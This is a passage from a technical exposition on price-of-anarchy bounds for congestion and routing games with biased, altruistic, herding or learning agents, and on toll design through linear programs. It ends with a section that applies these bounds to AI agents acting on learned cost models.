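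The approximate-equilibrium method for bounded errors also applies to finite games and to players who learn. If a player misjudges the costs of her strategies by an error factor of at most q and has no regret under those misjudged costs, her average true cost is at most q times that of any fixed alternative. For affine congestion games with q < 3, Roughgarden's bound for approximate equilibria then becomes 5q/(3 − q). If costs can be off by a factor of 1.1 in either direction, q is 1.1² = 1.21 and the bound rises from 2.5 to 3.38. This holds even if players make different errors.

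### Do robust bounds accept bad outcomes?

A bound that covers so many kinds of play might be too permissive. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue that badly miscoordinated outcomes qualify as approximately optimal under smoothness bounds.

In one example, N players choose between two identical resources whose costs equal their loads. An even split has a total cost of N²/2. If all players choose the same resource, the total is N², which is twice the optimum and within the bound of 5/2. But each player's cost is then N, whereas choosing at random would have given her an expected cost of (N + 1)/2, whatever the others did.

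The arithmetic is correct, but the argument does not refute the bound. Crowding onto the same resource is not an equilibrium, because a player who moves lowers their cost from N to 1. Players who crowded together in every round would each have an average regret of N − 1. The theorem bounds the cost of every equilibrium at 5/2 times the optimum. It does not imply that every outcome within this limit is an equilibrium or is good for each player.

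Players without regret keep the total cost close to the optimum in this game, as a short original argument shows. In every round, each of a player's N − 1 opponents is on one of the two resources. The player's average costs of always using the first resource and always using the second therefore add up to N + 1, so the lower of the two is at most (N + 1)/2. A player without regret has an average cost no higher than that. The average total cost is then at most N(N + 1)/2, which is at most 1 + 1/N times the optimum when N is even. With 100 players, the total is at most 1% above the optimum.

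A player without regret does at least as well as she would with her best fixed strategy, and so at least as well as with any random choice among fixed strategies. One such random choice guarantees her safety level, which is the lowest expected cost she can secure no matter how the others play. Her cost under no-regret play therefore never exceeds that level, although for a biased player this holds only for perceived cost.

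Piliouras and colleagues make a stronger point about the examples that prove the bounds tight. The three-player game above, with all costs equal to the load, gives the worst case of 5/2 for selfish players. When everyone takes the detour, each player is indifferent between staying and returning to her own resources. If there is any chance that another player returns, she strictly prefers to return too. Piliouras and colleagues prove that learners whose moves steadily lower Φ never approach this equilibrium unless they start at the edge of the strategy space. The upper bound still holds, but such learners may do much better than the bound.

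The altruistic version of the game has the same weakness. The total cost is 27 if no player or one player returns, 21 if two do and 9 if all three do, so a full altruist also prefers to return if there is any chance that another player will. In the cost-sharing trap, however, each player strictly loses by moving alone if M is slightly below n/(1 − β), so a small chance that others will move does not make her move. Therefore, not all the harm that altruism does in finite games depends on instability.

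They also construct no-regret algorithms whose players use strictly dominated strategies in every round, even in affine congestion games. A strictly dominated strategy costs a player more than some alternative no matter what the others do, so having no regret is a weak standard of rationality. The cost bound still applies to these players.

The bounds also depend on the form of the cost functions. Suppose two players choose between two identical resources, each of which costs each user 0.0001 when used alone and 0.01 when shared. The line through these values has a negative intercept, so it is not affine in the sense used here, which requires non-negative coefficients. If both players choose at random, the expected total cost is 0.0101, which is 50.5 times the optimum of 0.0002. Piliouras and colleagues show that such ratios have no upper limit. They note that cost functions fitted to data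 can easily have negative coefficients, so anyone applying the 5/2 bound to a fitted model should check the signs of its coefficients first.

Learners who react too strongly may never reach low regret. Piliouras and colleagues study a large population that chooses between two roads, each costing x^p at load x. If drivers adjust their choices in large enough steps, nearly all of them switch roads every day. The average cost approaches 2^p times the optimum, far above the price of anarchy. A driver who stayed on one road would have it nearly to herself every other day and halve her average cost, so each driver's regret stays at about 1/2.

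The finite-time bound has a large-traffic version that allows for this. For p = 1, it bounds the average cost by (4/3)(1/2) + (1/2)/(3/4) = 4/3, while the actual cost is about 1. Smaller steps would reduce the regret, but Piliouras and colleagues estimate that with m routes and costs of degree p, the number of rounds needed can grow at least as fast as m^(2p). With ten routes and degree four, that is on the order of a hundred million rounds, during which the error term may matter more than λ̂/(1 − μ̂).

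## Populations in which agents are biased differently

The biased smoothness proof for large traffic assumes that all drivers perceive the same cost on a road. In real traffic, some drivers ignore a toll that others take seriously, and some add a margin to time estimates that others trust. We can't bound the cost of a mixed population by taking the worst of the bounds for its types, because the mix can do worse than any type would alone.

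### Two types that do harm only together

A network from Brown shows the problem. Drivers, who make up one unit of traffic, choose between a slow road that costs 2, a narrow road that costs 2x and a wide road that costs 1. Half of them cannot use the wide road.

If everyone is selfish, the drivers with limited access take the narrow road and the others take the wide one. Each driver has a cost of 1, which is optimal. If everyone is fully altruistic (β = 1), the total cost is again 1.

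Now suppose that only the drivers with limited access are altruists. The selfish drivers may all take the narrow road, where each incurs a cost of 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as on the wide road. An altruist perceives the narrow road's cost as 4x = 2, so she has no reason to leave the slow road. The total cost is then 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5. The altruists incur twice the cost of the selfish drivers to avoid slowing them down, even though the selfish drivers could move to the wide road without increasing their own cost.

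To see where the proof breaks, write f^i_e for the load that drivers of type i put on road e at equilibrium and f*^i_e for their load in the optimum. Each type satisfies its own variational inequality, and adding these up gives

Σ_e Σ_i ĉ^i_e(f_e)(f*^i_e − f^i_e) ≥ 0.

With a shared bias, only the total load on each road would matter. The narrow road carries half a unit both at equilibrium and in the optimum, so it would contribute nothing to this sum. But in the mixed population, altruists who perceive a cost of 2 replace selfish drivers who perceive a cost of 1, so the road contributes 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. This equals the difference between the cost of 1.5 and the optimal cost, and neither type's biased smoothness inequality allows for this extra term.

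Meir and Parkes avoid the combined sum. They bound the cost of each type separately, using a property of the network.

### Serial-parallel width

A *minimal cut* is a set of roads whose closure would separate the origin from the destination, but only if every road in the set is closed. Meir and Parkes call a set of roads *parallel* if some minimal cut contains all of them, and *serial* if some route contains all of them. The *serial-parallel width* of a network is the size of the largest set that is both parallel and serial. Roughly, a network of width k has k separate routes and another route that shares a road with each of them.

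In the Braess network, closing the roads from s to a and from b to t cuts t off from s, and the route through a and b uses both roads. The width is therefore at least 2. The only minimal cut with three roads consists of those from s to b, a to b and a to t. No route uses all three, so the width is exactly 2.

Series-parallel networks have width 1. Meir and Parkes cite a proof that, among networks without cycles, they are the only ones.

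### The externality theorem

Suppose that one unit of traffic, with any mix of types, travels from a common origin to a common destination on a network of width k. The externality theorem limits how much the other types can hurt a driver of type i. Her perceived cost at equilibrium is at most what it would be if the network carried k units of traffic, all of type i.

For the proof, let f be the actual equilibrium and g the equilibrium with k units of type i. Suppose that type i's perceived cost were higher under f than under g. Under f, no route looks cheaper to her than the one she takes, so every route that g uses would look more expensive to her than it does under g. Each of these routes must therefore contain a road that is more expensive, and hence busier, under f. We mark one such road on each of these routes.

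The marked roads block every route that g uses. We can drop unnecessary ones until the rest form a minimal cut of those routes, and adding some roads that g leaves empty extends this to a minimal cut of the whole network. All k units of g cross the remaining marked roads, so g's loads on them add up to at least k. Each of these roads carries more traffic under f, so f's loads on them add up to more than k. But f has only one unit of traffic, so some driver's route must contain more than k of these roads. Those roads are serial because they lie on one route, and parallel because they belong to a minimal cut. The width would then exceed k, which is a contradiction.

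The proof uses only type i's own choices, so it holds even if the other agents are altruistic, mistaken or malicious. On a series-parallel network, a driver is never worse off, as she perceives it, than she would be if every driver were of her type.

On the Braess network, drivers of other types can nearly double the cost to a driver of type i. Suppose that the roads from s to a and from b to t each have cost x, where x is the amount of traffic on the road, and the other roads have zero cost. A population of only type i would split evenly between the two outer routes, and each driver's cost would be 1/2. If 99% of the drivers are instead of a type that always takes the route through a and b, they use both of the roads with cost x, and the remaining 1% each have a cost of 0.995. With two units of type i, each driver's cost would be 1, so the theorem's limit is almost exact. Meir and Parkes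 show that the limit is tight in this sense on every network of width 2 or more.

They also state the theorem for drivers with different origins and destinations, but in that case it needs a further condition. The last step of the proof treats another driver's trip as part of a route that a driver of type i could take. This is valid in a network without cycles, because the driver of type i could join the trip at the first marked road and leave it after the last.

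The theorem can fail when there are cycles, as in the earlier example of three groups that misjudge costs and each take the other groups' two roads instead of their own. Each group has two separate routes, so the width is 1, and the perceived cost is 2.83. The perceived cost would be 2.12 if all three units belonged to one group, because they would split evenly. This counterexample is original. The bounds below assume that all agents share an origin and a destination, which Meir and Parkes call a symmetric game.

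### From one type's cost to the average bias

The theorem concerns perceived costs, and we want to bound true ones. Let the true costs be (λ, μ)-smooth and type i's perceived costs (λ_i, μ_i)-smooth, and let (λ̂_i, μ̂_i) be the biased smoothness constants that connect them. Write r_i for type i's share of the traffic and OPT_k for the lowest true cost of routing k units. Meir and Parkes link four comparisons:

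1. A type i driver's true cost is at most 1/(1 − μ̂_i) times her perceived cost.
2. By the externality theorem, her perceived cost is at most what it would be among k units of her own type.
3. By ordinary smoothness, the total perceived cost of those k units is at most λ_i/(1 − μ_i) times the perceived cost of the truly optimal assignment.
4. The perceived cost of that assignment is at most λλ̂_i/(1 − √μ)² times its true cost, OPT_k.

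Dividing OPT_k by k gives the cost per unit of traffic, so type i's total true cost is at most

r_i · λ_i/(1 − μ_i) · λλ̂_i/((1 − √μ)²(1 − μ̂_i)) · OPT_k/k.

If true and perceived costs are affine, λ_i/(1 − μ_i) is 4/3 and λ/(1 − √μ)² is 4. Sending k times as much traffic along the optimal routes multiplies the cost per driver by at most k, so OPT_k is at most k²·OPT. The bound becomes

(16k/3) · λ̂_i/(1 − μ̂_i) · r_i·OPT.

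The bound for unbiased drivers uses only the second and third comparisons. Their total cost is at most 4k/3 times their share of the optimal cost, r_i·OPT, whatever the other drivers do. On the Braess network this factor is 8/3.

Adding up the bounds for all types gives

BPoA ≤ (16k/3) · Σ_i r_i λ̂_i/(1 − μ̂_i).

The sum is an average of the types' shared-bias bounds, weighted by their shares of the traffic, so a small group with a large bias adds only a little to it. On series-parallel networks, k is 1, and the same argument gives an average-bias bound for any smooth costs. The constant factor in that bound depends on the cost functions. Kleer and Schäfer had proved a similar result for drivers who differ only in toll sensitivity.

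We can improve the constant if we know each type's error factor q_i. The first and fourth comparisons then contribute a factor of q_i together, and for affine true and perceived costs

BPoA ≤ (4k/3) · Σ_i r_i q_i.

This version is original. Because it treats each type separately, it also works when biases vary continuously, as in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), which describes each group by a distribution of valuations. The sum is then the average error factor.

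The factor k cannot be removed from the bound. An example is the Braess network with costs of x on the roads from s to a and from b to t, plus a direct road from s to t that costs 4. Most drivers again insist on the route through a and b. A minority exaggerates congestion eightfold, so each outer route appears to cost more than 4, and these drivers take the direct road. In the optimum, everyone uses the outer routes at a cost of 1/2, so the minority's cost is eight times the optimal cost. Meir and Parkes generalize this example and show that a type's cost can grow in proportion to both its own bias and k.

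A bound based on average bias also depends on judging outcomes by true cost. Suppose that 1% of the drivers on Pigou's two roads value time a thousand times as highly as the rest. How highly a driver values time doesn't affect her choice of road, so everyone takes the narrow one, and the ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost in hours is the usual 4/3. If we add up the drivers' own valuations instead, the best assignment reserves the narrow road for the 1%, and the equilibrium is about ten times as costly. Meir and Parkes use a similar example to show that the ratio has no upper limit when costs are measured by drivers' own valuations.

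### One percent of biased drivers on steep roads

The average-bias bound for the Braess network assumes that costs do not rise too steeply. Meir and Parkes give an example in which they do. The roads from s to a and from b to t cost (2x)^M, and the others are free. Unbiased drivers split evenly between the outer routes, so each road that isn't free has a load of 1/2 and each driver's cost is 1.

Now suppose that 1% of the drivers wrongly believe that the roads from s to b and from a to t have a very high cost. They drive from s to a to b to t instead, so the load on the roads from s to a and from b to t rises from 0.5 to 0.505 each. An unbiased driver's cost is then 1.01^M. This is 1% more than before for M = 1, about 4% more for M = 4, 2.7 times as much for M = 100, and about 21,000 times as much for M = 1,000.

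The externality theorem still holds, but it compares the unbiased drivers' cost with the cost of twice as much traffic, which would be 2^M. No bound in terms of OPT alone holds for all M. The same construction works on any acyclic network that is not series-parallel.

No realistic road has an exponent near 1,000, and the harm in this example is small on roads with moderate exponents, but the bounds do not reflect this. For affine costs, the factor for unbiased drivers on the Braess network is 8/3 whether the others make up 1% or 99% of the traffic. Meir and Parkes describe it as an open challenge to find a bound on the harm that becomes negligible when there are few adversarial agents.

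### Bounds that ignore the network

The earlier bound of (d + 1)q^(d+1) for drivers with different errors does not involve the width. Meir and Parkes base it on a result of Gairing, Monien and Tiemann, which uses the largest factor ψ by which two types disagree about the cost of the same road. For perceived costs that are polynomials of degree at most d, the proof gives

BPoA ≤ (d + 1)qψ^d ≤ (d + 1)q^(d+1).

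The second step holds because two types whose errors stay within the limits can't disagree by more than q.

The intermediate form can be more useful than the final one (again an original observation). For affine costs, if q is 4 but the types differ from each other by at most 10%, the intermediate form gives a bound of 2 × 4 × 1.1 = 8.8. The approximate-equilibrium bound is 16 because it does not use the similarity between types.

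All bounds that do not include the width depend on the worst bias in the population, however rare it is. The following table compares the average-bias bound with the approximate-equilibrium bound for affine costs when some drivers exaggerate congestion eightfold and the rest are unbiased.

| Share who exaggerate eightfold | Series-parallel network | Network of width 2 | Any network |
|---|---|---|---|
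| 1% | 1.43 | 2.85 | 64 |
| 10% | 2.27 | 4.53 | 64 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 12.00 | 64 |
| 100% | 10.67 | 21.33 | 64 |

The last row shows how loose these bounds are. If everyone shares the same eightfold exaggeration, the exact worst case is only 2.286 on any network. The average-bias bound is most useful when the biased group is small and the network is simple.

### Mixtures of altruistic and selfish drivers

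Brown's three roads belong to a family of worst cases. On series-parallel networks with polynomial costs of degree d, he proves that a mixture costs at most

1 + d · min(a, 1 − a)

times as much as all-selfish traffic, where a is the share of full altruists. The harm is greatest when the two groups are equally large. For affine costs the factor is then 1.5, so the mixture can do more damage relative to selfish traffic than selfishness does relative to the optimum (4/3). For degree four the factor is 3, compared with a price of anarchy of about 2.15.

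The altruists bear this loss, because by the externality theorem with k = 1 they cannot make selfish drivers worse off than in an all-selfish population. In the three-road example, the selfish drivers' cost is 1 in both cases, and the altruists' cost doubles. Brown points out that the result also applies to marginal-cost tolls when only some drivers respond to them.

The damage depends on the altruists being unable to use the wide road. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that more altruists never raise the total cost if the network is series-parallel and every driver can use every route through it. The theorem covers only populations in which each driver is either fully altruistic or fully selfish.

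Closing a single route is enough to break the guarantee. In their example, two units of traffic can take either a direct road or a two-stage trip with two roads at each stage. One set of costs that reproduces their totals gives the direct road a cost of 3. At each stage, one road costs x when it carries x units of traffic, and the other has a fixed cost of 1. The route that combines the two fixed-cost roads is closed.

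If everyone is selfish, half the drivers use the congestible road first and the fixed road second, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone pays 2, for a total of 4. If half the drivers are altruists instead, the selfish drivers may take both congestible roads, still at a cost of 2. An altruist perceives a congestible road with a load of 1 as costing 2, so every two-stage trip appears to cost her at least 3. The direct road also costs 3, so she has no reason to leave it, and the total is 2 + 3 = 5. If drivers could combine the two fixed roads, the altruists would do so at a cost of 2 and the total would return to 4.

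### Is a diverse population better than a uniform one?

*When Does Diversity of User Preferences Improve Outcomes in Selfish Routing?* (2017) compares a diverse population with a uniform one that has the same average preference, rather than with all-selfish traffic. Drivers minimize travel time plus a second criterion, such as a toll or the variance of the delay, and differ in how much weight they give it. According to Meir and Parkes's summary, diversity never raises the social cost on series-parallel networks. They describe a close technical connection between this result and their own theorem.

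The social cost in this result must include the second criterion as drivers perceive it, because the claim is false for travel time alone. Adding a toll of 1/2 to Pigou's narrow road shows this. If all drivers give the toll a weight of 1, they perceive the narrow road's cost as x + 1/2, so they split evenly between the two roads. This split minimizes the average travel time, at 0.75, and every driver perceives a cost of 1.

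Now let three quarters of the drivers ignore the toll and one quarter give it a weight of 4, so that the average weight is still 1. The drivers who ignore the toll take the narrow road and pay 0.75, while the others take the wide road and pay 1. The average perceived cost falls from 1 to 0.8125, but the average travel time rises from 0.75 to 0.8125. Diversity thus helps the drivers by their own standards and hurts them by the planner's. (This example is original.)

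### Drivers who follow the crowd

Some agents may not minimize any cost. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies large populations that mix rational players with players who copy the most common choice. Herding players can create new equilibria, but only if the share of rational players is small enough.

For example, suppose 40% of the drivers on Pigou's roads are rational. If the herd is on the wide road, the rational drivers take the narrow one and need only 0.4 hours. The herd is still the majority, so it stays. The total travel time is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.76, close to the optimum of 0.75. But if the herd is on the narrow road, the rational drivers join it and everyone needs an hour. If more than half the drivers are rational, only the second outcome is possible, because the herd would follow the rational majority to the narrow road.

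Vyas and colleagues find that rational players always benefit from the presence of a herd. On series-parallel networks, the externality theorem likewise implies that a herd cannot make rational drivers worse off, because the theorem assumes nothing about how the other drivers choose. The effect on the population as a whole depends on where the herd goes. Vyas and colleagues find that adding a link to a traffic network with a substantial herd can improve efficiency if a planner can steer the herd, and may reduce it otherwise.

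### Mixed biases in finite games

Meir and Parkes leave open whether a similar analysis works for finite games. They ask whether proving biased smoothness separately for each type of agent would still give a guarantee for the mixture. The inequality for finite games already allows each player her own bias, but it must hold for the whole mixture at once.

Existing results cover populations with different biases only for particular biases and games. Chen and colleagues give bounds for mixtures of altruistic and selfish players, but they analyse each mixture jointly rather than type by type. The approximate-equilibrium method allows players to have different errors, but its bound uses only the worst error factor.

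A finite congestion game with selfish players usually has a guaranteed pure equilibrium, which players reach by improving their choices one at a time. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) shows that this guarantee can fail when some players are altruists. Smoothness bounds for learners still apply in such games if one can prove the smoothness inequality for the mixed population.

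## Designing agents' objectives to lower the bound

So far we have taken the agents' biases as given and bounded the harm they can do, but sometimes a designer can choose the bias. A road authority sets tolls, and an engineer who programs a team of sensors writes the cost function that each sensor minimizes. Agent i then acts on a designed cost J_i, while the designer judges the outcome by a system cost C. The worst-case ratio of C at equilibrium to its optimal value is a BPoA with J_i as the perceived cost, though work on design calls it the price of anarchy. For the engineer, it bounds how far from optimal the team can end up if the sensors' learning rule leads them to an equilibrium.

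### When the designed costs do not add up to the system cost

The ordinary smoothness proof for finite games needs two conditions. The individual costs must add up to at least C in every outcome, and for every pair of outcomes s and s*

Σ_i J_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

Tolls and rebates easily upset this proof. Take affine congestion games, where the true costs satisfy the inequality with constants (5/3, 1/3) and the bound is 5/2. If a toll doubles every player's cost, nobody behaves differently, but the best bound that ordinary smoothness can give rises to 22/3, or about 7.33. If a rebate halves every cost instead, the inequality holds with (5/6, 1/6). The formula λ/(1 − μ) then gives 1, as if every equilibrium were optimal. That is false, and the proof does not support it, because the halved costs add up to less than C. (Both calculations are original.)

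Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, prove that the ordinary bound is never tight for a game in which the J_i always add up to more than C. They note that the bound is lowest when the J_i add up to exactly C. A designer who relied on this bound would therefore see no reason to do anything other than divide the true cost among the agents.

They replace the two conditions with one, which they call *generalized smoothness*:

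Σ_i J_i(s*_i, s_−i) − Σ_i J_i(s) + C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s),

with λ > 0 and μ < 1. The bound is again λ/(1 − μ), by the same argument as for biased smoothness. If C is the sum of the true individual costs C_i and we write Ĉ_i for J_i, the left side becomes

Σ_i [C_i(s) + Ĉ_i(s*_i, s_−i) − Ĉ_i(s)],

which is the left side of the biased smoothness inequality for finite games. Generalized smoothness also covers system costs that are not a sum of individual costs.

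Rescaling the J_i is harmless here, as it was for biased smoothness: for the doubled costs above, the constants (10/3, −1/3) give 5/2 again.

### Computing the exact worst case

Finding the best λ and μ by hand is often a lot of work. For congestion-type games, Chandan and colleagues turn the search into a *linear program*, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

In these games, a resource with k users adds h(k) to the system cost, and each user acts on a designed cost F(k). In an ordinary congestion game with tolls, h(k) is k times the true cost per user, and F(k) is that cost plus the toll. Suppose that a resource has x users in s and y users in s*, and that z players use it in both. A player who uses it in both outcomes does not change its load by switching and still faces F(x), while a player who newly joins faces F(x + 1). The resource therefore satisfies generalized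 smoothness if

h(x) + (y − z)F(x + 1) − (x − z)F(x) ≤ λh(y) + μh(x).

This is not yet suitable for a linear program, because the bound to be minimized is the fraction λ/(1 − μ). Setting ν = 1/λ and ρ = (1 − μ)/λ solves the problem. The bound becomes 1/ρ, so the program maximizes ρ subject to

h(y) − ρh(x) + ν[(x − z)F(x) − (y − z)F(x + 1)] ≥ 0.

The only variables are ν and ρ. The constraints must hold for every combination of x, y and z, and for every basic type of resource. Affine games need two types, one whose cost equals its load and one with a constant cost, because any affine resource is a weighted sum of the two.

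The number of constraints stays manageable partly because the program checks types of resources instead of pairs of outcomes, whose number grows exponentially with the number of players. Each constraint is also linear in the overlap z, so for given x and y it is enough to check the smallest and largest possible z. With 100 players, this leaves 20,001 constraints per type, compared with 176,850 for all combinations of x, y and z.

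The resulting bound is exact. In the usual case, two constraints hold with equality at the solution, one that would tighten if ν increased and one that would tighten if it decreased. Chandan and colleagues use these constraints to build a worst-case game, with n resources arranged in a ring for each constraint. In one outcome, player i uses x consecutive resources starting from the i-th, and in the other she uses y consecutive resources, with an overlap of z. With the right weights on the two rings, every player is indifferent between her two options, so the first outcome is an equilibrium. It costs exactly 1/ρ times as much as the second. The bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore for players who use no-regret learning.

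### Two players on affine resources

For two players, we can solve the program by hand. On resources whose cost equals the load, h(k) = k² and F(k) = k, and nine combinations of x, y and z are possible. Two of them determine the answer:

- If one player uses the resource in s and nobody does in s*, the constraint is ρ ≤ ν.
- If one player uses it in s and the other uses it in s*, the constraint is ρ ≤ 1 − ν.

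Both constraints hold with equality at ν = ρ = 1/2, and this point satisfies all the others. The price of anarchy for two players is therefore 2, as Chandan and colleagues report. They point out that an earlier program, which ignores the overlap z, gives the looser bound of 2.5. That program includes combinations that require a third player, such as two users in s and a different user in s*.

The two constraints also describe a worst-case game. Each player has a private resource and a public one, and every resource's cost equals its load. A player can use both of her own resources, or only the other player's public resource. If both use their own resources, each has a cost of 2. A player who switched alone would share a resource and still have a cost of 2, so this is an equilibrium. If both switched, each would have a cost of 1.

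### Choosing the best cost function

To design F, we treat its values F(1), …, F(n) as variables too. The constraints then contain products of ν and F, but multiplying all designed costs by the same number doesn't change how agents behave, so we can absorb ν into F. This makes the program linear again, and solving it gives both the best F and the resulting price of anarchy.

Chandan and colleagues solve a separate program of this kind for each type of resource. The worst of the resulting bounds also holds for games that mix the types, because the designed functions all use ν = 1. With arbitrary functions, mixing types can raise the price of anarchy above that of any single type. For example, with three players, the price of anarchy is 2.5 for resources whose cost equals the load and 2 for constant-cost resources on which players act as if the cost equalled the load, but it can reach 2.6 in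 games with both types.

In the two-player case, three constraints now determine the solution for resources with cost k (the solution is an original calculation):

- F(1) ≤ 1,
- ρ ≤ 1 + F(1) − F(2),
- 4ρ ≤ 1 + F(2).

The best choice is F(1) = 1 and F(2) = 1.4, which gives ρ = 0.6 and a price of anarchy of 5/3. Constant-cost resources need no change.

Players who share a resource thus act on a cost of 1.4 instead of their true cost of 2, a rebate of 0.6 for sharing. In large traffic, the ideal toll does the opposite and raises the apparent cost of congestion. Here, the rebate partly offsets the congestion that players would add for themselves by switching. In the game above, switching to the other player's public resource now appears to cost 1.4 instead of 2, so both players switch and reach the optimum.

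### How much design can gain

With more players, the gains are similar for affine costs and much larger for steeper ones. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, computed the price of anarchy for several kinds of toll when resource costs are polynomials with non-negative coefficients:

| Degree | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best constant local toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
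|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

For affine costs, the best local toll lowers the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.012, which *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* also reports. For polynomial costs of degree four, it lowers the price of anarchy by a factor of almost five.

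A *local* toll depends only on the cost function of the resource it applies to, while a *global* toll can also depend on the rest of the network and the players. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that local tolls still work when roads open or close or when drivers change their destinations. For affine costs, giving up global information raises the price of anarchy by less than 1%. Even a local toll that doesn't vary with congestion achieves most of the improvement in the table.

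Marginal-cost tolls, which are optimal in large traffic, are worse than no toll at every degree. A selfish player who pays such a toll behaves like a full altruist, so for affine costs the value is 3 in both cases. Two players are enough to reach it. If we double the costs of the private resources in the game above, a player who uses her own resources has a cost of 3. The other player's public resource would cost her 2 plus a toll of 1, so she stays. The total is 6, compared with an optimum of 2. (This version of the game is original.)

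These figures cover every polynomial up to the given degree, so they can be far too high for a particular application. Traffic engineers often model travel time as T(1 + 0.15(x/K)⁴), where T is the travel time on an empty road and K is the road's capacity. Chandan and colleagues applied their program to this formula with 50 players and whole-number capacities from 1 to 50. Without tolls, the price of anarchy was about 36, compared with 268 for all polynomials of degree four.

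In a team of machines, specially designed utilities can give a lower price of anarchy than the obvious design, which gives every agent the system's own objective. Chandan and colleagues compared the best designed utilities with the shared objective on 100,000 randomly generated problems in which agents choose resources and each additional agent at a resource adds less value than the one before. The designed utilities reduced the price of anarchy by a factor of about 1.14 on average. Agents who share the true objective, like full altruists, can get stuck in outcomes that no single agent can improve.

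### Agents who cannot observe all the others

Designed costs usually depend on how many others use a resource, so agents need to observe each other. In *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, Singh and Brown (2026) study what a designer can guarantee when some agents cannot see what others are doing. They measure welfare instead of cost. Their ratio is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal welfare, so higher is better and 1 is optimal.

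In a *set cover game*, a site's full value counts as soon as one agent covers it, and further agents add nothing. If all agents observe each other, the best design guarantees about 63% of the optimum. Singh and Brown prove that if even one agent cannot observe one other, no design can guarantee more than 50%, no matter how large the team is.

A small original example shows why. Sites A and B are worth 1 each. Sensor 1 can cover either site, and sensor 2 can cover only A. If sensor 1 cannot observe sensor 2, it gets the same utility from either site under any design, so it may choose A and leave B uncovered, which reduces welfare from 2 to 1. If A is worth slightly more than B, sensor 1 always chooses A.

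Further missing links do not lower the guarantee as long as at least one agent in every pair can observe the other. It stays at 50% when each agent's utility is the welfare it would add if the agents it observes were the only others. The guarantee falls further when several agents cannot observe anyone. If κ agents in a larger team are blind but the rest can observe everyone, the best guarantee is 1/(1 + κ), or 25% for three blind agents. Those three may all choose the same site, which might also be the only one available to a fourth agent.

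Missing information does not change the best guarantee when each additional agent at a resource adds at least as much value as the one before. If k agents at a resource produce w(k) times what one agent produces there, the best guarantee for n agents is n/w(n) on every observation network, and agents can achieve it by ignoring one another. This guarantee may still be poor even if every agent observes all the others. For example, it is 10% for ten agents when w(k) = k².

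In problems between these cases, each additional agent at a resource adds some value, but less than the one before. Singh and Brown studied such problems numerically for teams with some blind agents. Utilities designed for full observation remained close to the best possible after observation links failed, which suggests that a designer need not know in advance which links will fail. Singh and Brown have not proved this in general.

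Their guarantees cover only pure equilibria, which may not exist for some combinations of network and utilities. The exact calculation also becomes harder as the number of groups grows. Singh and Brown's linear program groups agents that observe the same agents and are observed by the same agents. By their formula, 15 agents require 452 constraints if they form a single group and more than a billion if each forms its own.

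### Improving the worst equilibrium can spoil the best one

A game can have several equilibria, and a design that improves the worst one may make the best one worse. The *price of stability* is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal cost, again in the worst game of a class. *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) proves that, for all convex costs that never fall as the load rises, the price of stability equals the price of anarchy under the local tolls that minimize the latter. For affine costs both ratios are 2.012, so in some games even the best equilibrium costs about twice the optimum.

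The two-player design shows how this happens. Suppose a resource costs each user its load, and player 1 has to use it. Player 2 can share it or use another resource that costs 1.5. Without a toll, sharing would cost her 2, so she uses the other resource, and the total cost is 2.5, which is optimal. With the rebate, sharing appears to cost 1.4, so she joins player 1, and the total rises to 4. This is the only equilibrium, and its total cost is 1.6 times the optimum. As the cost of the other resource falls towards 1.4, this ratio approaches 5/3, the price of anarchy of this design.

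For two players and affine costs, we can calculate both ratios for a range of designs. Suppose that on a resource whose cost equals its load, a single user acts on the true cost of 1, and two users each act on a designed cost f. The following values are original:

| Designed cost f when two players share | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (best worst case) | 1.667 | 1.667 |
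| 1.7 | 1.875 | 1.481 |
| 2 (no toll) | 2 | 1.333 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.143 |
| 3 (marginal-cost toll) | 3 | 1 |

Within this family, improving one ratio always worsens the other. With more players, having no toll is not a good compromise, because the 2021 paper by Chandan and colleagues shows that for affine and quadratic costs, some local tolls improve one ratio without worsening the other.

Which ratio matters more depends on whether the designer can influence the equilibrium that agents reach. Under marginal-cost tolls, as under full altruism, when a player switches strategies, their perceived cost changes by exactly as much as the true social cost. Certain noisy learning rules then lead agents to the optimum with probability 1. An engineer who also programs the learning rule can therefore use marginal-cost tolls and avoid their bad equilibria. A road authority cannot choose how drivers learn,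 so it has more reason to use the design with the lowest price of anarchy.

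## AI agents with misspecified or learned objectives

Many AI agents act on a cost or reward model fitted to data, and the fitted model can differ from the intended one in ways that nobody chose. Biased smoothness can model this situation with a true game, where costs are what the designers or the people affected care about, and a perceived game, where costs are what the agents have learned to minimize.

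Suppose a fleet of delivery vans chooses routes with a learned model of travel times. The model may be wrong about a road because the training data contain few trips on it. Or it may predict travel times perfectly but leave out the noise that residents suffer, which the city counts as a cost. In both cases, Ĉ_i is the cost that van i minimizes and C_i is its true cost. For the C_i to add up to the social cost, each C_i must include the harm that van i causes to bystanders.

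Applying biased smoothness to learned costs, as below, is an original extension, and so are the calculations, except where a source is named.

### A bound for small absolute errors

The bounds based on the error factor q apply if a learned cost stays within known factors of the true cost. But a prediction model is often off by an absolute amount, such as a few minutes, and when the true cost is near zero, even a small absolute error can be a very large factor. A bound in terms of absolute error is then more useful.

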